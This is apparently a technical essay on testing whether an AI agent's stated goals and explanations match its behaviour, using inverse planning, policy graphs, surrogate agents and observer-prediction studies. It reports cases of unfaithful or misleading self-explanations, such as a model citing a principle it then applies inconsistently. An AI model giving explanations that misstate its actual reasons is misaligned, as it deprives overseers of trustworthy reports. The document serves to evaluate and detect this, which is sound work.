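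Suppose the hospital robot's stated goal is again "I deliver urgent items first", and the rival account is that it goes to the nearest item. At a fork, turning left reaches the urgent item 1.39 minutes sooner, while turning right reaches the nearest item 0.85 minutes sooner. With β = 1, the probability of a left turn is exp(1.39) / (exp(1.39) + 1) ≈ 0.8 under the stated goal and about 0.3 under the rival account.

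In 20 independent choices, the robot goes left 12 times and right 8 times. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices under each goal and dividing one product by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

(0.8 / 0.3)¹² × (0.2 / 0.7)⁸ ≈ 5.7

The record is therefore about 5.7 times as probable under the stated goal as under the rival. By Bayes' rule, a tester who first thought the two goals equally likely should now give the stated goal a probability of about 85%.

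### Beating a rival is not fitting the data

That 85% is misleading, because the stated goal fits the behaviour poorly and its rival fits even worse. If the stated goal were right, the robot should have gone left about 16 times in 20, and it would go left 12 times or fewer only about 3% of the time. Under the rival goal, it would go left 12 times or more only about 0.5% of the time.

A robot that tossed a coin at every fork would be 5.4 times as likely to produce this record as a robot pursuing the stated goal. If the tester adds the coin-tosser as a third candidate and starts with equal probabilities for all three, the same log reduces the probability of the stated goal from 85% to 15%. A tester should therefore report both how the stated goal compares with the other candidates and how often a robot pursuing it would produce a record at least this far from the goal's prediction.

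The second result matters most when software compiles the list of candidates. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) applies Bayesian updating to language-model agents in conversation. The agent lists possible intentions for its partner, typically three to five, and revises their probabilities after each observation. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability within the list, so a wrong candidate can approach certainty if the right one is missing.

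A poor fit is worth reporting even when nobody has a better explanation. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, gave game-playing agents an anomaly detector to help them recognise when an opponent is deceiving them, even if they cannot understand how. This reduced exploitation by more sophisticated opponents in the two kinds of game tested. A tester can similarly reject "urgent items first" as the robot's goal before knowing what it is doing instead.

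The choice of β can change the verdict too. The table keeps the robot's record and the travel times fixed.

| β | Stated goal predicts left | Rival predicts left | Likelihood ratio for the stated goal | Chance of 12 or fewer lefts if the stated goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5.7 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.001% |

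At β = 0.5 the stated goal fits well enough, because a robot that erratic would often turn the wrong way. Baker and colleagues point out that in their simplest model, where an agent has one fixed goal, a low β is the only possible explanation for a detour. A tester who picks β after seeing the log can therefore make almost any stated goal fit by assuming the robot is erratic. Estimating β from trips where the goal is not in dispute is better. For instance, when only one item is waiting, the share of trips on which the robot takes the longer route shows how erratic it is.

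The total of 12 also doesn't show the order of the turns. Suppose the robot went left on nine of its first ten turns and on only three of its last ten. That sequence is about 340 times as likely from a robot that switched from urgent items to nearest items halfway through as from one that put urgent items first throughout. The tester should discount this figure somewhat, because they chose the switching point after seeing the data, but it is still strong evidence of a change.

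Baker and colleagues built a version of inverse planning in which the agent can change goals, with a parameter for the probability that it does so after any action. They showed 16 people animations of an agent moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals, and asked how likely each goal was. Of the models they compared, the one with changing goals best predicted people's answers in this experiment. This is good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, but it doesn't show that the method would find the goal of a trained policy.

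### Building a policy graph from the log

Inverse planning needs a Q-value for every action under every candidate goal, so the tester has to model the building and assume that the robot plans fairly sensibly. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) avoids both requirements by counting what the agent did. *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024) explains that using observations alone lets the method work on any kind of agent, as long as someone can record its actions and at least part of what it perceives.

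The tester first describes each situation with predicates, which are simple statements such as "holding nothing" or "tagged item within reach". Situations with the same description count as one state. The policy graph has a node for each state and a link for each observed step from one state to another. Each link records the action taken and how often that step occurred with that action, which gives an estimate of P(next state, action | state).

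The tester then proposes desires, which are hypotheses about what the agent is trying to do. A desire consists of a region of states and an action. For the hospital robot's desire to "collect the tagged item", the region could be the states in which the robot is at the shelf with a tagged item in reach, and the action could be picking it up. The tester can easily read from the graph the probability that the robot is in that region and the probability that it takes the desired action when it is there.

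These probabilities cover only the last moment of a trip, so the method also calculates an intention for every earlier state. The intention is the probability that the agent, starting from that state, will go on to reach the region and take the action. It is the sum over all paths from the state to the region:

I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state on the path)

Suppose the robot's 20 trips produced the following record, and each trip ends when the robot collects something or gives up.

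| State | Visits | What happened next | Intention to collect the tagged item |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the shelf, tagged item in reach | 10 | Collected it 9 times | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Left corridor | 12 | Reached the shelf 10 times; cleaners blocked the way twice | 10/12 × 0.90 = 0.75 |
| Fork | 20 | Turned left 12 times and right 8 times | 12/20 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Right corridor | 8 | Collected a letter | 0 |

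The calculation runs backwards, from the shelf to the corridor to the fork. Real graphs contain loops, so the algorithm keeps passing probability back to earlier states until the amount is negligible, usually less than 0.0001. It does not pass anything back through an action that already fulfils the desire, because otherwise it would count repeated collections and the result could exceed 1.

People easily read too much into a small probability, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention to the agent only in states where the intention's probability reaches a commitment threshold. They then measure interpretability, which is the share of the time that the agent has an attributed intention, and reliability, which is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once it is attributed.

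With a threshold of 0.5, the robot has an attributed intention at the shelf and in the left corridor. These make up 22 of its 50 recorded visits, so interpretability is 44%. Reliability is 82%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 also gives the robot an attributed intention at the fork, which raises interpretability to 84% but reduces reliability to 64%.

Reliability cannot be lower than the threshold, because it averages only the values that reached it. A figure of 82% should therefore be judged against a minimum of 50%, not zero. A high threshold can also exclude the choice in dispute, as it does here with the fork. A tester checking a stated goal should look at both the overall measures and the intention values where the candidate goals conflict.

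The predicates matter as much as the desires, since testers can't check a claim about urgency with a graph that doesn't record tags. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a small example to show why testers shouldn't choose predicates only for how predictable they make the agent look. An agent is rewarded for going up at a green light, which is rare, and penalised for going up at a red one. Grouping green with yellow makes the agent's actions look more predictable overall than grouping red with yellow, but it hides the one decision that earns the reward.

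### What the graphs found in a cooking game

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook onion soup. The agents must put three onions in a pot, wait, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it to a serving area. The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each and set the commitment threshold at 0.5. The desires they hypothesised were to start a pot, to add onions to a pot already started, and to serve soup.

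In one kitchen, a counter separated the agents, and only one of them could reach the pots and the serving area. When both agents had learned by reinforcement learning, that agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. Its partner fulfilled none of the desires, because its only useful job was to pass onions and dishes over the counter, which was not a listed desire. A low score can therefore mean that the tester's list of desires is incomplete.

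The most useful result for checking a stated goal comes from a kitchen where the agents worked in separate areas. One trained agent often fulfilled the cooking desires but never the serving desire, yet its team averaged about 758 points, the highest score of any pair in any kitchen. If that agent's explanation module had output "I am trying to serve soup", the team's score would have seemed to support that statement, but the agent's own action log would not.

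This doesn't show that the agent avoided serving, because it may never have stood at the serving area with soup in hand. The two basic probabilities can distinguish these cases. If the agent was often in the region but never took the action, that is evidence against the stated goal. If it was never in the region, the tester has to ask whether it could have got there.

A reliability figure alone is weak evidence of whether an agent has a goal. In a cramped kitchen, an agent that acted at random appeared highly reliable because its actions in a few states eventually fulfilled a desire, but it was in those states less than 0.1% of the time. In the same kitchen, the trained agents that specialised in serving had intentions attributed to them only about 15% of the time, since they appeared idle for most of it.

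*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) examines a doubtful intention value as an example. An agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot, yet its intention to serve was only 0.505. Its partner was standing near the dishes and might have been about to take one. The agent abandoned serving 49.5% of the time and left the job to the partner. An explanation such as "I am about to serve the soup" would therefore be wrong nearly half the time, even though the intention passes a threshold of 0.5.

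The graphs also treat steps and goals alike. The game gave points only for serving soup, but putting onions in pots counted as a desire and scored well. If one module output "my goal is to fill pots" and another "my goal is to serve soup", the same log could support both statements.

### Driving logs

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving. Eleven predicates described features such as speed, lane position, and nearby pedestrians and crosswalks. The desires included safe ones, such as stopping for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

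Overall, the car had an attributed intention 75.7% of the time and fulfilled it with 92.0% probability. Lane keeping accounted for most of this, and few people would ask for an explanation of it. The intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6% of cases. Montese and colleagues suggest that in the remaining cases the car may have steered around the pedestrians, or they may have been outside its lane.

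By day, the car had the intention to stop or brake for a stop sign 2.6% of the time and the intention to ignore one 3.6% of the time. "Ignoring" covered any action other than braking or stopping while the car was moving near a sign, and the log recorded an action every half second. A car that coasted for half a second and then braked would fulfil both desires on one approach. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the car ran a stop sign. To measure that, the tester would need to define a desire that covers the whole approach.

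Errors in the log can also look like inconsistencies. In one scene, the car began moving to the left lane shortly after joining a main road, but its intention to change lanes appeared only later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the dataset's map, which was missing part of a lane divider. The dataset also did not record the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed every light was red. Some of the apparent failures to stop probably happened at green lights.

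In the same scene, another vehicle cut in and the car braked, but the list of desires lacked the right goal, avoiding a collision. The method's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by an expected 0.008. A builder should make the module return "no listed goal explains this action" when the best available reason is that weak.

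Agents can also have several goals at once. Montese notes that the car in this scene may have had two goals, to change lanes and to stay safe, and prioritised safety when the other vehicle appeared. Most current methods assume one goal or rank separate candidate goals by probability. Her work on how agents prioritise several intentions is still in progress.

### Several goals can fit one record

A tester who has a complete, error-free log and knows exactly what the agent would do in every recorded state may still be unable to identify its goal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. A key difficulty was that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every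 policy is optimal under that reward, so it is consistent with any log.

Two less trivial cases follow from the formula for inverse planning. Doubling all the Q-values and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from the log whether an agent cares a lot but chooses erratically or cares less but chooses carefully. Adding the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between actions affect the choice. For example, if the robot gained a point whenever it entered the lift lobby and lost a point whenever it left, it would take the same routes as before.

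Some of these differences, such as the scale of the robot's rewards, don't matter to a nurse. But it matters a lot to a nurse whether the robot puts urgent items first or always turns left, and a log can't show which it does if every urgent item was on the left.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy stand out most from worse ones. This gives the tester a single answer, but it breaks the tie without adding evidence about the agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed agents that are rewarded for keeping some randomness in their choices. They showed that a tester can resolve the ambiguity by observing such an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors (the weight it gives to later rewards). Testers can't usually change a finished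 robot's discount factor, so using different environments is the practical option.

### Incompetence can look like a different goal

The ambiguity gets worse when the agent isn't good at its job. Suppose the robot has learned to avoid a ramp in the left corridor because its wheels slip there. Its log will show it passing over urgent items on the left and collecting letters on the right, as if it preferred letters. Scoring the log with a high β would favour the wrong goal, while using a low β would model the robot as erratic, although it avoids the ramp every time.

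Any method that infers rewards from behaviour has to assume some relation between the two. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact mathematical conditions for how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of the standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes faulty. The robot on the ramp departs from the tester's assumption systematically, so collecting more data would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

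One remedy is to learn how an agent behaves when it pursues each goal, including the mistakes it makes. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating demonstrations, then scores a partly observed trajectory under each policy. It recognised goals better than standard methods based on reinforcement learning when behaviour was suboptimal or consistently biased. The tests used controlled environments with a fixed list of goals, so they don't show what happens when the real goal is not on the list. To use this method on the hospital robot, the tester would need demonstrations from a robot that slips on ramps and is known to put urgent items first.

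Policy graphs have a related weakness, because an intention value depends both on what the agent chooses and on what its surroundings allow. In one pair of Overcooked agents, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that an agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass onions. Its intention to cook was low during those periods because it had to wait, not because it lacked interest in cooking. In another episode, an agent carrying soup got stuck near the serving area, repeatedly trying to interact with an onion on the counter. The recorded data did not include this situation, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear.

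Montese proposes separating the two factors with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to serve the desire. At the hospital fork, the robot's actual intention was 0.45. If it had always turned left and picked up the tagged item, it would have succeeded whenever the cleaners were not in the way, giving a potential intention of 10/12, or about 0.83. The gap between 0.45 and 0.83 comes from the robot's own actions, and the remaining 0.17 comes from the blocked corridor. The gap can include clumsiness, such as a failed attempt to grip a box, so it is not a pure measure of the robot's goals.

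### Choosing trips that separate the candidates

A few well-chosen trips can provide more evidence than a long log. At the fork, the probability of going left is 0.8 under the stated goal and 0.3 under the other goal. If the stated goal is right, the tester would need about nine trips with choices like this, on average, for the evidence to favour it by 100 to 1. The tester would need about 660 trips if the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.75, and two or three if they were 0.95 and 0.1.

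In Baker and colleagues' mazes, a small change in layout changed what people inferred about an agent's goal from its path. A wall stood between the agent and two of the goals. When the wall was solid, going round it was close to the shortest path to both, so people judged the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, an agent heading for the lower goal could have gone straight through, so people who saw it go round judged that goal much less likely.

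For the hospital robot, the tester can list the candidate goals and look for trips on which they would lead to different choices. The entries below show the choice each goal would usually lead to.

| Trip | Urgent items first | Nearest item first | Habit of turning left | Urgent items first, but avoids the ramp on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent item on the left, nearest item on the right | Left | Right | Left | Right |
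| Urgent item on the right, nearest item on the left | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Both on the left | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| Both on the right | Right | Right | Left | Right |

The first two rows together give each of the four candidates a different pattern, though no single row separates them all. A tester whose log contains only the first kind of trip can't tell a preference for near items from trouble with the ramp. If the robot turns right on both kinds, the tester should give it a route to the left that has no ramp. If it then fetches urgent items from the left, it already had the stated goal but could not act on it, whereas if it still turns right, it may have a habit of doing so.

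Sometimes the hospital's existing logs already contain the trips needed to tell the possible goals apart. If they don't, no analysis of the logs can make up for the missing trips. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a policy graph cannot explain what would follow from an action the agent never took during recording. When the logs lack the necessary trips, the tester should report which goals remain possible and which trips would distinguish them, even if nobody at the hospital had thought of any goal other than the stated one.

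## Testing whether an explanation predicts the agent

A good explanation of an agent should let someone predict what the agent will do in new situations, and a tester can check those predictions without seeing inside the policy. When a log lacks the trips that would show which of two goals the agent is following, the tester can work out what the explanation implies about such trips and then run them. If the hospital robot really puts urgent items first, anyone who knows this should be able to predict its choice on a trip it has never made.

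*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes software that turns records of a trained agent's behaviour into a short written summary of its strategy. The summaries agreed closely with experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to explanations based on demonstrations. But as summaries become more abstract and fluent, it becomes harder to tell whether they reflect what the agent does, which makes it more useful to test whether they predict its behaviour.

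An explanation's predictive value is different from its faithfulness. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a network's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, although nobody could read them and predict its output. An explanation may therefore fail to predict because it is hard to use, not because it is false. A false explanation can also predict well. "Urgent items first" predicted the behaviour of a robot that always turned left, because the urgent items in its building were on the left.

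### Running the explanation as an agent

A surrogate agent acts only on the explanation module's model of the original agent. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, introduced surrogate agents as a test for policy graphs, which count how often an agent took each action in each kind of situation. They used Cartpole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A run succeeds if it lasts 200 steps and fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track. The original agents were neural networks that took the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity as input.

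The explanations replaced these numbers with ten predicates, such as "pole falling left" and "cart moving right". After 2,000 runs of an agent, software could use the counts to answer questions such as "What will you do when the pole is falling left?" Earlier researchers had compared such answers with sentences written by experts. Climent and colleagues objected that a person could judge whether an answer made sense, but not whether it was related to the agent's behaviour. So they built a surrogate that looked up the current situation in the explanation at every step and took the action it gave.

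In many runs the surrogate dropped the pole or left the track. Climent and colleagues suspected that the network had learned that a pole can lean to one side and stay steady because the cart is moving, and that the predicates could not express this. After they added two predicates, "stuck left" and "stuck right", the surrogate performed well. Reading the explanations would probably not have revealed the gap, because "the pole is falling left, so I push left" sounds sensible even when the predicates leave out another situation.

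This repair is puzzling because, under the published definitions, a pole counts as "stuck" only when its velocity is exactly zero, which should almost never happen with continuous values. The code may have allowed a small margin. Anyone who repeats the test should check how often a new predicate applies before crediting it with an improvement.

Climent and colleagues then trained 15 agents for each of seven training lengths, from 10,000 to 70,000 steps, and built a surrogate for each of the 105 agents.

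| What chose the actions | Successful runs | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% | The level the surrogate has to match |
| Surrogate | 78.16% | The explanation contains enough information to do the task |
| Original or surrogate, chosen at random at each step | 72.95% | The surrogate's actions rarely upset what the original is doing |
| Original or a random action, chosen at random at each step | 5.54% | The original cannot recover from arbitrary substitutions |
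| Random actions only | 0.00% | Luck is not enough to do the task |

Without the 5.54% result, the 72.95% might simply reflect the original agent correcting the surrogate's mistakes. Cartpole has only two actions, so a random action matches the original's choice half the time. Mixing in random actions therefore changed only about a quarter of all moves, but this was enough to ruin nearly every run.

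Another useful control would have been to mix each original agent with the surrogate of a different agent, or with a simple hand-written balancing rule, because two competent agents might work well together even if neither resembles the other. If those mixtures also succeeded about 73% of the time, the result would show that the surrogate can balance a pole, but not that it captures this particular agent.

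### Equal success with different choices

Climent and colleagues ran all the policies from the same random starting points, which let them compare individual runs. The correlation between how far the original and the surrogate moved the cart was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that the runs fell in the same order for both. For the movement of the pole, the correlation was 0.55. They concluded that the explanations give a rough picture of an agent's general strategy but may not explain precisely what it does in every case.

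The surrogate also failed in different places from the original agent. A noticeable number of its runs ended after 25 to 50 steps, probably because the predicates describe a steeply leaning pole too crudely. Yet for agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the originals never reached 80%. Climent and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy graph generalises well. It is also a warning, because a surrogate that always takes the agent's most common action cannot predict the agent's occasional mistakes, and a hospital may care more about when its robot will fail than about when it will succeed.

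For the hospital robot, the surrogate could be an ordinary route planner with the goal "urgent items first". If both deliver 95% of items on time, this is weak evidence that they share that goal in a quiet hospital, where almost any order of deliveries would meet the deadlines. A robot that always went to the nearest item might also reach 95%. A more informative test is to give the surrogate each situation the robot actually met and compare their choices one at a time. If they run separately, one early difference puts them in different corridors, and their later choices are no longer comparable.

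A surrogate that makes the same choices as the agent may still have a different goal. In Langosco and colleagues' game, a surrogate that ran to the coin and one that ran to the end of the level would both have matched the agent throughout training.

A surrogate also needs an action in situations that the explanation does not cover. "Urgent items first", for example, does not determine which of two urgent items to take. If a programmer adds a default, such as taking the nearer one, part of the surrogate's success comes from the default. Climent and colleagues had this problem with situations that never came up in the recorded runs, so they had the software use the most similar recorded situation. A tester should count how many choices came from the explanation and how many from such additions.

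Alvarez-Napagao, Tormos and colleagues, in *Policy graphs in action*, later reported surrogates that closely resembled the original agents in two environments.

### Giving the explanation to an observer

A language model's explanation is usually free text, which a tester can't easily run as a program. But an observer (a person or another language model) can read the explanation and predict what the model will do. For example, a model might answer yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explain that all birds can fly. An observer who believes the explanation should expect the model to answer yes for penguins too. Chen and colleagues use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation supports such predictions. They measured precision, the share of an observer's predictions that match the model's answers, and generality, which is higher when the explanation allows predictions about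 more varied questions.

On yes/no questions that required several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, which Chen and colleagues considered low. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written afterwards. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training a model to give explanations people approve of might not make the explanations more accurate.

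To check that observers were using the explanations, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, but it would hardly have changed if the observers had been relying on their own knowledge. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers could predict the model without an explanation, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations contributed.

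*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual remedy, which is to have the observer predict twice:

prediction without explanation = P(x, y, x′)

prediction with explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

An observer P sees the original question x and the model's answer y, then predicts the model's answer to a new question x′. P does this both with and without the model's explanation e. Only e differs between the two conditions, so a change in P's accuracy measures the explanation's effect.

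### The positive case

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models current in early 2026. Each model read a short description, such as a patient's age, symptoms and test results, then chose between two answers, such as heart disease or no heart disease, and explained its choice. For the new question, the researchers used another record from the same public dataset that differed in at most two features. They made sure the similar records they drew on had a mix of correct answers.

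Six of the seven datasets used real records, covering health, income, employment and bank marketing. Using real records avoided impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars, for which they generated pairs with the same kinds of people in different numbers. The seven datasets contained 7,000 pairs of questions in total.

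Five language models acted as observers. The table gives their average accuracy for some of the models they had to predict. The last column shows how often all five were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
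| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, this is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the Qwen3 models, the explanations written for users helped more than the full reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

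Explanations were much less useful in some cases than the averages suggest. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The normalised gain on these dilemmas averaged 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, so its explanations made the predictions worse.

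Mayne and colleagues call a case "highly misleading" if all five observers predicted incorrectly when given the explanation, which happened 5–15% of the time depending on the model. The definition does not require the observers to have predicted correctly without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict either way, so the figure does not measure how often an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

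Researchers obtained many of the older critical results by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the explanation mentioned its influence, or by looking for errors in a model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests become uninformative once models stop falling for hints and making such errors, and that they don't measure what explanations get right. Their disagreement with Chen and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chen's group considered a precision of about 80% low, while Mayne's group made a positive case from accuracies of 70–82%. The figures are not directly comparable because the questions differed, but much of the disagreement is over whether to judge an explanation against perfect prediction or against having no explanation.

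The positive result also depends on the task. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses to realistic prompts, many from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Observers predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the five observers did better with Qwen3-8B's explanations than with the conversation alone, although Mayne and colleagues had measured a normalised gain of 29% for the same model.

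Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without a reasoning trace, which may account for part of the difference, but the task probably accounts for more. A patient record lists about ten features, and an explanation that identifies the right one is often enough to make the prediction, whereas the cause of an odd reply could be anywhere in a long conversation. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain such behaviour, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

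### When the observer already knows the answer

An observer can predict an agent well without learning anything from its explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guessed a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test items, so an observer who always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, observers scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same ambiguous texts misled both.

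Explanations changed these predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanation seemed to matter little. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists, one method listed words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. Observers averaged 71.2% with both methods. These observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of an explanation.

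An obvious fix is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class 1", but this lets an explanation raise the score just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class. It gave no information about how the classifier worked, yet scored higher than every real concept-based method.

The same problems would arise with the hospital robot. Most people would guess that it fetches urgent samples first, so they might predict it well without reading its explanation. A tester could call the tags "blue" and "white" instead of "urgent" and "routine", but if the explanation revealed that blue meant urgent, observers could rely on their expectations again. Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy explanation as a baseline, using several observers, choosing unfamiliar tasks and testing more of the cases in which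 the agent makes errors. For the robot, the last of these would mean including many trips on which it does something a sensible porter would not.

### When a false reason predicts well

Suppose the robot goes to the nearest item, while its module outputs "I deliver urgent items first". Two items, one of them urgent, are waiting on each of 100 test trips. The urgent item is also the nearer one on 80 trips, but not on the other 20.

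| What the observer goes by | Correct on the 80 trips where the goals agree | Correct on the 20 trips where they differ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesswork | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| A belief that hospitals put urgent items first | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| The stated goal, urgent items first | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| The real goal, nearest item first | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The false explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 80% for an observer who would otherwise guess. This normalised gain of 60% is higher than any model achieved in Mayne and colleagues' study. The gain is zero for an observer who already expected urgent items to come first, so the same explanation can look very informative or useless depending on who reads it. The 20 trips on which the goals differ are a clearer test, because predictions based on the stated goal are less accurate than guessing on those trips.

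Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible reason would help by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Average normalised gains across families were 30–36% with the models' own explanations and 28–33% with the replacements. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to how the original had decided. Most of the gain is thus no evidence that a model was reporting on its own decision process, although the original explanations could still be true, since two models may give the same answer for the same reason.

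Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points to models' knowledge of themselves. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change each one's behaviour, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

Part of the gain may also come from explanations simply making observers more likely to expect the same answer as before. When a model's answer stayed the same on the new question, observers wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without an explanation and 12–20% of the time with one. Any confident defence of the original answer might have this effect. A tester can check for it by scoring changed and unchanged answers separately, and by comparing the observers with a rule that always predicts the same answer as before. For Qwen3 0.6B, which gave almost the same answer throughout each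 dataset, that rule would presumably have beaten the 69.5% that observers achieved with its explanations.

### Choosing situations where the goals disagree

An example from Mayne and colleagues shows what a good test situation looks like. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only recently joined, while Claude stressed that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the new question, she had been there longer and had more education. The two explanations now implied different answers, and the models did answer differently. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

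A tester can run the same kind of test on the hospital robot, using trips where the stated goal and rival goals would lead to different behaviour. One group of observers reads the stated goal, another reads a rival goal and a third reads neither. If the stated goal is right, the first group should make the best predictions on these trips. Giving some observers a rival goal also shows whether observers base their predictions on what they read.

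The new trip should differ from the explained one in only a few ways. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a model explains its comparison of the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The new question compares a pea with a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer must know the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation does not mention. Similarly, a trip involving two lifts would test whether observers know the robot's estimated wait for each. In Mayne and colleagues' tests with one model, the gain shrank as they allowed more features to change.

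The tester should also repeat each trip several times, as when counting mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less. They excluded the cases in between.

Some agents do choose at random, and this scoring is unfair to their honest explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily. That may have been true, but Mayne and colleagues could not check it from a single answer. If the robot's module reports a tie, observers should predict how often the robot will go each way, and the tester should compare their predictions with the robot's choices over repeated trips.

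If nurses will rely on the explanations, some of the observers should be people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models in its two-stage test.

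## Testing by changing the explanation or the scene

A stated reason can predict an agent's action without causing it. To find out whether the agent uses the reason, a tester can change the reason and see whether the action changes too. This works only if the agent writes its reasoning before it acts. If the explanation comes afterwards, the tester has to change the scene instead, for example by moving the hospital robot's urgent item.

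### What overwriting a reason should do

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a formal definition for driving models that reason in three steps: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". If a tester overwrites the decision, the definition requires that

P(trajectory | do(decision = new), scene, earlier text) = P(trajectory | new decision)

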